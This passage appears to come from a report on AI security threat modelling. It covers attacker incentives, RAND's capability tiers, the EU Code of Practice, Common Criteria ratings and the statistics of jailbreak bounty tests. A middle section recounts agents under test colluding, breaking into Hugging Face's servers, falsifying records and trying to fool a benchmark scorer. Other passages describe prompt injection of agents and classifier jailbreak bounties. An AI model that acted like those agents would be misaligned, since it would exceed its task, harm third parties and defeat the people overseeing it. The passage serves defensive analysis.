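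Hospitals and insurers both have large sums at stake. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* estimates that about $2.3 billion of spending nationwide may be tied to more aggressive coding with AI. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated. It attributes the rise to older and sicker patients, simpler cases moving out of hospitals, and changes in coding rules. It also accuses insurers of using automated tools to cut payments without reading medical records, while describing their members as sicker when that brings in more money. According to a report it cites by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans.

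Both associations have members who would profit from being believed. But even in the insurers' account, hospitals used AI to find profitable codes, not to fool an image classifier. Finlayson and colleagues predicted something close to this when they wrote that adversarial techniques could automate the search for the code combinations that pay best. They identified the right incentive, but hospitals seem to have found an easier way to act on it than attacking a classifier.

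Forged images attract attackers for the same economic reason. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* reports that the insurer Aviva has seen more claims supported by AI-generated pictures and altered documents, particularly for cars. Insurance Business' *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* describes faked scans as an emerging concern. The American insurer Highmark is introducing software to detect them, and radiologists in a study it cites could tell real X-rays from fakes with only 75% accuracy. Deceiving a human claims handler is not an attack on a model, but a forger could send the same picture to a model if the insurer replaced the handler with one.

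### Other attackers and what they gain

The applicants who hid text in about 1% of the hireEZ résumés stood to gain a better chance of an interview. An author who hides instructions in a manuscript, in case a reviewer gives it to a chat model, hopes for a favourable review. The money at stake may be small, but hiding text takes little effort and the likely punishment is light.

A thief who uses someone else's paid account with a model provider avoids paying for his own use and can also resell the access. If a stolen account allows $1,000 of use a day and buyers will pay 30% of the normal price, he makes $300 a day until somebody closes it. The account's owner may face a bill for the full $1,000, so the thief's gain is a poor measure of the harm. A spending limit of $100 a day would cut the thief's income to $30, although it wouldn't make the account any harder to break into.

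A company that copies a rival's model by collecting its answers saves some of the research, data and computing needed to build its own. By Becker's comparison with the next-best option, the gain is the difference between copying and the cheapest lawful way to get a similar model. The company therefore gains little if a free model is nearly as good, but it has a reason to send a great many queries if the rival's model is far ahead.

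Criminals may also attack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf with tools such as email or a web browser. The attacker's gain depends on what the user has allowed the agent to do. A thief gains little from an agent that can only read web pages, and much more from one that can make payments. Even small payments add up if the attack reaches many agents, as they do in mass email scams. If a criminal plants instructions on a page that 10,000 agents read, 1% of them follow the instructions, and each of those sends him $100 without needing the user's approval, he collects $10,000.

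State-linked groups do not have to make a profit, because a government can fund an attack that loses money. They may want a frontier model's weights for military or intelligence work, or want to use the model to break into other systems. In the second case, the gain comes from a victim who may have no connection with the provider. Foreign courts can rarely punish the attackers. With F close to zero and G a matter of national policy, the profit condition rules out very little, so it is more useful to ask what such a group can spend.

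### What incident records miss

A provider can check these estimates against incident records, but the records are incomplete, most obviously because they omit attacks that nobody noticed. If a radiologist never finds a manipulated scan, there may be none, or they may be impossible to recognise.

The size of this gap depends on the quality of the checks. By a common rule of thumb, if no cases are found in a sample of n, the true rate could be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 100,000 scans, that is 0.003%, or three scans. But if the check would catch only one manipulated scan in ten, finding none in 100,000 is no stronger evidence than finding none in a perfect check of 10,000. The true rate could then be as high as 0.03%, or 30 of the 100,000 scans. If nobody checks the scans, a clean record is compatible with any rate of manipulation.

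Records also depend on what people choose to count. An insurer may file a forged photograph under motor fraud without noting whether a person or a model accepted it. Blue Cross Blue Shield and the hospitals' association each report suspicious codes from the other side. An attack that failed, or that someone considered and abandoned, usually leaves no record, although it would show the provider who was interested in attacking its system.

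Companies that suffer an embarrassing incident can keep quiet about it. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, has called for AI companies to systematically log misbehaviour by their own systems and let independent researchers examine the most serious cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. When METR investigated one such case at OpenAI, its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

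### Motives without a price

Not every attacker wants money. Some people try to get past a chat model's restrictions out of curiosity, and others attack an organisation because they object to its politics or want revenge on a former employer. Becker's reasoning can include them, since a gain can be anything a person values, but these gains are hard for a provider to estimate because they have no market price.

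A control that usually deters attackers may even attract a curious one. Someone who enjoys a challenge finds a system more interesting when it is difficult to break, so raising C can also raise G. This person may do little damage, but publishing the method would make the attack easier for people with worse intentions.

Harm and likelihood are harder to assess separately when the motive is revenge or sabotage. A saboteur gains more as the damage grows, unlike a thief, who wants money and has no particular wish to hurt the patient. The triage model scored low for likelihood because few people could profit from fooling it, but someone who hates the hospital might attack the model to make it miss a stroke. Ideological attackers can be similar, and some may welcome a public trial that would deter a thief.

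Such attackers may already be insiders. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes hypothetical scenarios in which insiders corrupt the data that medical systems learn from. In one, an employee with access to the hospital's image archive makes a pneumonia detector miss cases in a particular group of patients, and the paper estimates that detection would take six to twelve months. Because the scenarios are constructed and have "medium" confidence ratings, they are little evidence of how often anyone does this. But they show that C can be very low for someone with legitimate access, so an insider might act on a motive that would be too weak for an outsider.

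An attacker's gain can also be hard to express as a monetary value when the attacker means well. The doctor in Finlayson and colleagues' opioid example wants her patient to have a drug that she believes he needs. They also imagine researchers who adjust borderline trial results because they think the product will save lives. Neither the doctor nor the researchers would appear on a list of criminals, and the threat of punishment may be less of a deterrent to people who think they are doing right.

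For motives like these, a provider can reasonably skip calculating G and ask who has access and how much damage they could do. An unhappy customer of a résumé ranker can do limited harm, but an unhappy engineer with access to a frontier model's weights can do a great deal. A provider should not need evidence of a grudge before restricting that access.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer had asked them to, and OpenAI had not assigned Hugging Face as a target. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days to find out what the agents had done and why.

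The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an agent can break into software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found a way to exchange messages, and those with impossible tasks began working together to cheat. According to METR, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

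METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept a false success. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, which they had worked out within about four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Early reports, including The Decoder's, had said instead that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions.

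The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on the check they were trying to defeat, and METR's understanding is that the flags they had in the first few hours would have been enough to pass. In terms of the profit condition, the intrusion gained them nothing, but the passing score they expected from it influenced their behaviour.

Some of this fits the condition surprisingly well. An agent with an impossible task was like the applicant with no chance of the job, because it would fail if it followed the rules. The agents also responded to the risk of detection by trying to falsify the records they thought the scorer would read. METR found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, although the falsified entries it saw were small tests.

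Individual gain does not easily explain some of the agents' behaviour. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, more than individual gain would have predicted. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but said they joined because the research into cheating would be useful and they wanted to help their peers.

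METR's account of the motive has limits. It relies heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not fully record what determined their actions. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems, which METR calls often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes.

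A list of Hugging Face's likely attackers based on human motives might have included thieves after private models, extortionists, and rivals. It would hardly have included AI agents taking a test and looking for clues about their examiner. Those clues had no market price and were of almost no use to anyone outside the test, so nobody could have predicted the agents' interest from the value of Hugging Face's property. Prison and fines do not deter software. A court can punish the company that runs the agents, but that helps only if the company foresees the behaviour and can prevent it.

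An analysis of incentives can cover AI agents as attackers if it starts from what their task rewards. OpenAI could have foreseen that an agent facing an impossible task and an automated scorer might try to deceive the scorer. It was much harder to predict that the attempt would lead to Hugging Face. A company that tests its agents can therefore estimate the danger better than a company they may attack, and it should include its own agents among the possible attackers.

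The case does not appear to be unique. Citing METR, The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar incidents in which agents left their test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. The provider of a résumé ranker may never encounter an agent escaping from a laboratory, but it may well encounter one that an applicant has told to get him interviews. That agent could hide text in his résumé without the applicant deciding to cheat, so the provider's estimate of how many applicants are dishonest would not help predict this.

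## What an attacker can spend

People who want to attack a system are not always able to, and the reverse is also true. A job applicant may be desperate to get past a résumé ranker but know nothing about language models, while an intelligence service could probably break into most recruiting companies but has little reason to try. Even an attack that meets the profit condition takes money, time and skill up front. A hacker with EUR 10,000 and a free month cannot carry out an attack that costs EUR 1 million, even if it would bring in EUR 5 million, unless he finds partners.

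No provider can estimate the resources of every possible attacker, so security specialists sort attackers into tiers by their money, time, skill and access. The provider chooses the highest tier it intends to withstand, then considers whether anyone in that tier could carry out each kind of attack.

### RAND's five tiers

The American research organisation RAND set out five such tiers, called "operational capacity" categories OC1 to OC5, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on how to stop thieves from copying frontier models. Each category describes a single operation rather than the organisation behind it, so an intelligence agency might run an OC3 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. The table gives the main terms of the definitions, which RAND reprinted in 2026.

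| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no prior access |
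| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no prior access, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions, including spies | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
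| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, then a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. A gang with $100,000 to spend falls between OC2 and OC3, and a cautious provider would treat it as OC3.

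RAND pairs each tier with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which lists the measures that would probably stop an operation of that tier. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication. At SL2 the developer keeps the weights only on servers and must have outside reviewers test its security. SL3 requires an elite external team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests what an insider could do. SL4 isolates the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. If the weights fill a terabyte and the hardware lets out 10 kilobytes a second, copying them takes more than three years, while an OC4 operation lasts one. RAND is less confident about SL5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

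To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND researchers listed 38 methods of attack and combined experts' views on how feasible each one is for each tier. Eight methods were probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer that excludes states from its threat model can therefore leave out the measures that address only those eight. It still has to defend against the cheap methods. An amateur could afford the $180 USB cable RAND mentions, which gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

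The feasibility scores apply to a single operation against a company with only basic security, but the chance that somebody succeeds grows with the number of attempts. If 30 groups each try once, independently, with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets in is about 79%. Before a provider dismisses a tier because each operation would probably fail, it needs to know how many groups are in that tier.

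RAND warns that the price of an attack, which specialists often use to measure security, can mislead when the attacker is a state. Its example is a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An agency that uses the flaw against 50 targets spends $10,000 on each, which is within an OC2 attacker's total budget. The tiers therefore list existing infrastructure separately from the operation's budget.

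RAND's scale is also less suited to attacks other than the theft of weights. Its list of methods leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection because thieves rarely need them to copy a model. A job applicant who hides text in his résumé needs less skill and money than even OC1 allows, but unlike most of RAND's attackers, he has been invited to submit a file.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the tiers to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These are harder to guard than weights because a researcher can give them away in conversation. Experts consulted for the report judged several methods feasible even for OC1, including the use of exposed passwords, faulty configurations and former employees. Such methods succeed mainly because the defender has been careless. The report also allows for different levels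 within one company, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

The tiers do not specify how a tester should imitate an attacker in each one. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which improvements to AI security would achieve the most for their cost. Specifications for "adversary-calibrated" red-teaming came second, although they did not make the top ten for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and the paper acknowledges that the company could profit from the recommendations.

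### The attacker in the EU's Code of Practice

RAND's third tier has also found its way into European rules. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models. A provider that signs up must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include "non-state external threats". The Code defines them as hostile operations by non-state actors that

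- are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- spend several months, with a total budget of up to EUR 1 million for the specific operation
- have major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the target organisation.

Suppose "several months" means four and each professional costs EUR 10,000 a month. Wages then come to EUR 400,000, leaving EUR 600,000 for everything else. One browser flaw at RAND's example price would use up most of that. The group can therefore buy only one or two expensive tools, though it may already own others as part of its infrastructure.

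Most of this definition matches OC3 almost word for word, but RAND puts insiders in the same tier as outside criminals because stopping either takes a similar investment. The Code defines "insider threats" separately, without a budget, and includes AI models and accidental leaks as well as disgruntled employees and spies. This separation is useful because an engineer who already has access to the weights does not need EUR 1 million or a team of ten to steal them.

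Unlike RAND, the Code also includes the attacker's identity in its definition. A state-backed group that spends EUR 500,000 on a low-priority operation could fit into OC3, but it is not a "non-state" threat. The provider would have to consider it under the Code's remaining category, "other expected threat actors". The EUR 1 million figure therefore does not allow providers to ignore all attackers who work for a government.

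The definition applies to unauthorised access and to the theft or release of a model. For jailbreaks, the Code requires protections that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but it does not specify how much an attacker might spend. A provider could use the EUR 1 million figure to plan its jailbreak tests, but would have to justify that choice itself.

A provider does not have to meet the Code's security commitment if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

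### Rating an attack by what it requires

RAND's tiers start from the attacker. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, instead rate each attack by the resources it takes. Under the Common Criteria (2022) evaluation methodology, an evaluator who finds a weakness considers five factors:

- how much time an attacker would need
- how much expertise
- how much knowledge of the product
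- how much opportunity to get at it
- what equipment.

Each factor receives a value, higher for more demanding attacks, and the total determines the "attack potential" an attacker needs. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body, lists the categories as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

The table describes two attacks on the résumé ranker in these terms. In the first, the applicant uses hidden text. In the second, a hypothetical business poses as an employer, buys the ranker, and searches for wording it can sell to applicants.

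| Factor | Applicant hides text in his own résumé | Business searches for wording to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes | Weeks |
| Expertise | Can use a word processor | Can program and run automated tests |
| Knowledge of the product | Knows that employers screen automatically | Knows what a paying customer can learn |
| Opportunity | One application, which the employer has invited | Thousands of trial résumés |
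| Equipment | A home computer | A home computer and paid access to a language model |

The applicant's attack is at or near the minimum on all five factors, so its rating is Basic. If hidden text can change the ranking, the product would fail even an evaluation limited to the weakest attackers. The business needs more time, more skill and far more trials, so its attack rates higher. How much higher depends on details that the provider partly controls, such as whether a new customer can run unlimited trials on the first day.

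The higher rating may not last. According to the Common Criteria, readily available information and tools can substantially raise an attacker's potential. Once the business sells its wording, a buyer needs only a few minutes and a home computer, so an attack that took weeks of work is then rated Basic.

The Common Criteria also say when an evaluator may stop testing. In an evaluation against Moderate attackers, for example, the evaluator does not have to test for weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit. If he finds one anyway, he reports it as a "residual vulnerability" and the product can still pass. Evaluators therefore already use a form of proportionality, with the attackers named in advance and the known residual vulnerabilities recorded. FMV asks evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities only from the next category up, since they would not normally notice the more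 demanding ones. The list is therefore incomplete, and a short list does not show that a stronger attacker would find little.

Attacks on AI systems do not fit the method perfectly. The evaluator has to rate a weakness as either exploitable or not exploitable in practice, but the same prompt injection may work on one attempt in five. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many attempts the attacker gets and count them under the method's time and opportunity factors. Five attempts against a chat model take almost no effort, but an applicant trying to manipulate a system that screens applications may get only one.

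### How much effort real attackers make

For years, much of the research on attacking AI models assumed an attacker with far better access than most real ones have. Many published attacks use gradients, which measure how a small change to each part of an input would alter the model's output. Computing them directly requires the kind of full access that Finlayson and colleagues had to their medical models. Apruzzese and colleagues disputed this assumption about access in a paper whose title claims "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the academics and practitioners who collaborated on that work could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients.

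*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that watch a network for intruders. It notes that outsiders can neither see inside such a system nor send it trial queries, so simple changes made blindly are more practical. This is weak confirmation, because the paper takes the point from Apruzzese and colleagues and uses it to argue against resource-intensive defences.

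An attacker who does not compute gradients can still be dangerous. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever version works best, and repeats. This attacker needs more trials than one with gradients, but much less knowledge of the model. A provider may reasonably give gradient attacks a low priority, but it should not assume that its model is safe from random trial and error.

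Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both see the model and submit inputs to it, as a typical gradient attack requires. The figure rose to 34.6% if the attacker did not need to see the model.

Survey respondents also said how many queries an outsider could make. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that published attacks needed to copy a model or to fool one without access to its internals.

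| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Papers on fooling a model that need this many | Papers on copying a model that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

(The other 19.1% of respondents did not answer.)

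Most of the systems Grosse and colleagues studied allowed either very few queries or an unlimited number, while researchers had concentrated on the range between. An attack that needs 1,000 queries is useless against a system that allows 50, and if there is no limit, the attacker doesn't need to keep the number that low. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers had been "too generous" to the attacker, though every type of attack they considered was possible against some of the systems.

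Researchers had also assumed that attackers had a lot of access to training data. In most of the poisoning studies that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the data. Yet 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 6.6% said it was public. An attacker might still reach the data before the company collects it. Even among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, a tenth took more than 75% of it from public sources. Almost half of all respondents also further trained a model made by someone else, so an attacker could corrupt that model instead of their data.

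These figures come from volunteers in 2023, and Grosse and colleagues did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The figures are a poor guide to chat models and agents, which must accept text from strangers to be useful. The survey also measured the access a company gives outsiders, but an attacker can sometimes buy more. For example, an applicant gets no trial queries on the résumé ranker but may be able to get unlimited queries by buying a subscription.

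### What AI does to an attacker's budget

RAND's tiers combine people, time and money in proportions that suit human attackers. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits none of them. About 700 AI agents took part, a headcount between the 100 people of OC4 and the 1,000 of OC5. But the agents had been exchanging messages for less than a week, about as long as an OC1 operation lasts. The headcount exaggerates their strength, because an agent is not equal to an experienced professional. They were also running on a frontier developer's computers, which few criminals could match. Even so, a company can no longer assume that only a government could direct hundreds of attackers at one target.

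AI also changes what the Code's EUR 1 million would buy. The same group of ten has EUR 600,000 left after wages, and its members provide 40 months of work, or a little over three years. If AI agents could do a specialist's day of work for EUR 60, the remaining money would buy 10,000 days, or about 40 working years, compared with the 100 years of work in an OC4 operation. Even if only a quarter of the agents' work were usable, the group would gain 10 years of work, which would quadruple its capacity.

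The EUR 60 figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on how reliably agents can do specialist work. Money also cannot buy some of what OC4 attackers have. Agents may find software flaws, but they cannot give a gang a government's legal cover or its access to telephone networks. AI might therefore lift a criminal group to OC4 for attacks on software but leave it in OC3 for operations that depend on spies or break-ins.

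AI agents may matter more at the bottom of the scale. Amateur attackers (OC1) are limited mainly by skill, since the computing for an automated jailbreak search can cost less than their $1,000 budget. If an AI agent supplies the skill, an amateur can do some of what previously took a professional (OC2). There are presumably far more amateurs than professionals, so even a small improvement in each amateur's chances could greatly increase the number of successful attacks.

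The Code's attacker is "roughly comparable to" ten experienced professionals, but the European Commission text does not specify whether those professionals have AI agents. If they don't, the standard stays fixed while real groups with the same budget become more dangerous. If they use current tools, the standard rises as the tools improve, and a provider that met it last year may no longer do so. A model that is good at hacking would also make its thief more capable. The second interpretation fits the Code better, because providers must consider the current and expected capabilities of their own models when they decide which attackers to defend against.

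A Common Criteria rating can become outdated even if the product hasn't changed. An attack that took an expert two months when the evaluator rated it may later take an amateur with an AI subscription only a weekend. A provider that relied on the old rating should therefore review its justification when a much more capable model becomes widely available.

### Leaving an attacker out

When a developer chooses the highest tier of attacker to withstand, it also accepts the risk from the tiers above, whether or not it says so. If it secures its weights to SL3, for example, an OC4 operation could probably still steal them. RAND noted in 2024 that AI companies' voluntary safety policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be secure against, but did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures.

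A developer may exclude attackers because they have no interest in the system, as with foreign intelligence services and the résumé ranker, or because stopping them would cost too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting techniques and know-how at the top two levels could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and communication. Some measures might take years to prepare or need a government's help.

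These are serious obstacles, but they do not make an attack any less likely. States have the means and a motive to steal a frontier model's weights, so a developer that excludes them because of cost is accepting a risk. It needs to justify that risk by comparing the possible harm with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, as under ALARP, and not just by citing the attacker's tier. Keeping the model off the market would not solve the problem, because a thief can copy unreleased weights.

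Excluding attackers by tier can also exclude insiders without many readers realising it. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a company that announces protection "up to OC2" has left out its own staff. It is also easy to overlook the company's own government. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that steals in secret, and warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against organisations on their own soil.

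A provider may also need to defend one product against different tiers of attacker, depending on the attack. For manipulated rankings, the résumé ranker's provider can concentrate on applicants and the businesses that sell them tricks. The provider's database of applicants' personal details could attract a criminal gang, so OC2 or OC3 is a more realistic standard for protecting it. The triage model's provider has to consider extortionists, who may be as well organised as an OC3 syndicate, and hospital employees, who need no budget. For a frontier model's weights, planning should start at OC3, and the developer has to explain what it will do about the two tiers above.

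## What adversarial testing shows about the cost of an attack

RAND's tiers describe the resources available to an attacker. Whether those resources are enough depends on the attack cost, which is the least money, time and skill anyone needs to attack the system successfully. Adversarial testing is the most direct way to estimate the attack cost, because testers attempt the attack themselves and can record the resources they used. Their records are much easier to interpret when they succeed than when they fail.

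### Work factor and cost to break

Computer security has long had a similar measure, the work factor. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, advised designers to compare the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example was a four-letter password. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which might be enough against someone typing each guess at a terminal, but a computer trying a million a second would get through them all in less than half a second.

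Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that the work factor cannot always be calculated. A password's work factor depends on the number of possible passwords and the attacker's speed, both of which can be estimated. Many other protections fail because of a mistake in the design or the code, and nobody can calculate how long an unknown mistake will take to find. Jailbreaks pose a similar problem because a developer cannot list all the possible ones.

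The computer scientist Stuart Schechter suggested using a market price instead. In work published in 2002, including *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, he defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it. The owner can estimate this by offering a bug bounty, a standing reward for reporting weaknesses, and raising it until somebody claims it. If nobody breaks the system for $10,000 but somebody does for $20,000, the cost to break probably lies between the two.

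This price can be far too low if the best testers don't think it's worth trying. Suppose a specialist believes that 200 hours of work would give her a one in ten chance of breaking a chat model's protections. At $100 an hour, the attempt would cost her $20,000, but a $15,000 prize would earn her only $1,500 on average. She would need a prize of more than $200,000 to expect a profit. A criminal with the same skills who could make $1 million from the break would expect $100,000 on average for the same $20,000 of work, so he would attack even though the bounty remained unclaimed.

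### What a failed test can rule out

A successful test sets an upper limit on the time and money an attack requires. If a tester breaks into a system with a week's work and $500 of computing, an attacker with the same skill and access could do it with the same resources, even if many other testers have failed. The tester may have been lucky, and the next person might need longer, but the provider can no longer claim that the attack is beyond someone with those resources.

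A failed test gives only weak evidence of a floor. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and 20 independent attempts all fail. The probability of that is (1 − p)^20. If p were 14%, it would still happen about one time in 20, so at 95% confidence the provider can rule out only values of p above about 14%. For n failed attempts, the highest value it cannot rule out is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

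which is close to the 3/n rule for clean incident records. The table applies it to a system that 1,000 attackers, each as strong as the testers, will try to break once.

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest chance of success still possible | Successes that 1,000 attackers could then expect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 139 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

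These are the worst cases consistent with the test results, and the real chance may be much lower. But a provider that wants to be confident that probably none of the 1,000 will succeed needs a test about as large as the one in the last row, and few could afford to pay skilled people for 58,400 attempts.

Even these figures depend on several assumptions:

- The attempts are independent. If 20 people make 15 attempts each and every one of them keeps trying variations on a single idea, the 300 failures may be worth little more than 20. The ceiling on p then goes back up from 1% to 14%.
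- The testers are as capable as the attackers, with the same tools and at least the same access. Three hundred failures by amateurs say almost nothing about a professional.
- The system on sale is the one they tested. If the provider fixes a weakness or changes the model, it has to start counting again.
- The testers, or whoever scores their work, can recognise a success.

The 1,000 attackers also have to keep their methods to themselves. If one of them publishes a working jailbreak, the rest can copy it, and the number of successes then depends on how fast the provider responds.

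### Anthropic's bounties

Some of the most detailed tests of this kind come from Anthropic, which protects its Claude chat models with classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and block it if it seems to be about something forbidden, such as making a weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

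Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten questions were answered with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and sent in 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report had more than five.

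The strength of this lower bound depends on what counts as one attempt. If each active participant made one attempt, up to 1.6% of similar people might still find a universal jailbreak. If every hour of work had the same chance of success, the rate could be as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. The attacker described in the EU's Code of Practice has ten professionals for several months. Over four months, at 160 hours a month each, they could work 6,400 hours, more than the estimate for all the participants together. At that highest rate, they would find about four universal jailbreaks. The bounty was therefore a serious test against individuals, but it could not rule out success by a team of that size.

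The pay was also low. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. One exercise in the review by Feffer and colleagues paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours' work, ten times as much per hour. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants earned their money as soon as they reached half the detail, and that a better incentive might have led them to find more powerful attacks.

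Other features of the test make the failures more convincing. The participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit a report after learning which of their answers had met the standard. A real attacker without scientific training would have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one. However, the classifiers tested were a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the floor applies to a product that hardly anyone would want to use. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95% of prepared jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers, but the bounty hunters had not attacked it.

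Some participants did best by exploiting the scoring, getting long answers full of harmless technical detail that happened to earn points. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, until Anthropic found that a fault had let participants read a little more of the model's answer after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable when judging how well classifiers work. It should count when estimating the cost of an attack, because an attacker would also have benefited from the fault.

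In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration of a system of the same kind, with eight levels. It held for five days and an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts before someone passed all eight. Four people did so, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. The earlier trial involved a similar number of hours but had the opposite result. The filters, questions and participants had all changed, so it is hard to say which made the difference. A provider therefore cannot assume that a floor measured on one version of a system applies to the next.

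### Later versions and outside experts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several generations of these filters. The test now had eight questions, and a "high-risk vulnerability" meant an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Version | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
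|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | Four at half the detail, found in 27 hours on average |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | One at half the detail, found in 100 hours |
| A cheap check, then a stricter one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | None at close to full detail |

The oldest version in the table shows why queries are a poor unit for counting attempts. Four people needed only 27 hours on average to find a way past its filters on every question, yet a tester who sent it 300 queries would have had a 99% chance of finding no high-risk vulnerability. By the earlier formula, those 300 failures would have looked like strong evidence of security. A provider can therefore report thousands of failed queries without having tested against even one determined person.

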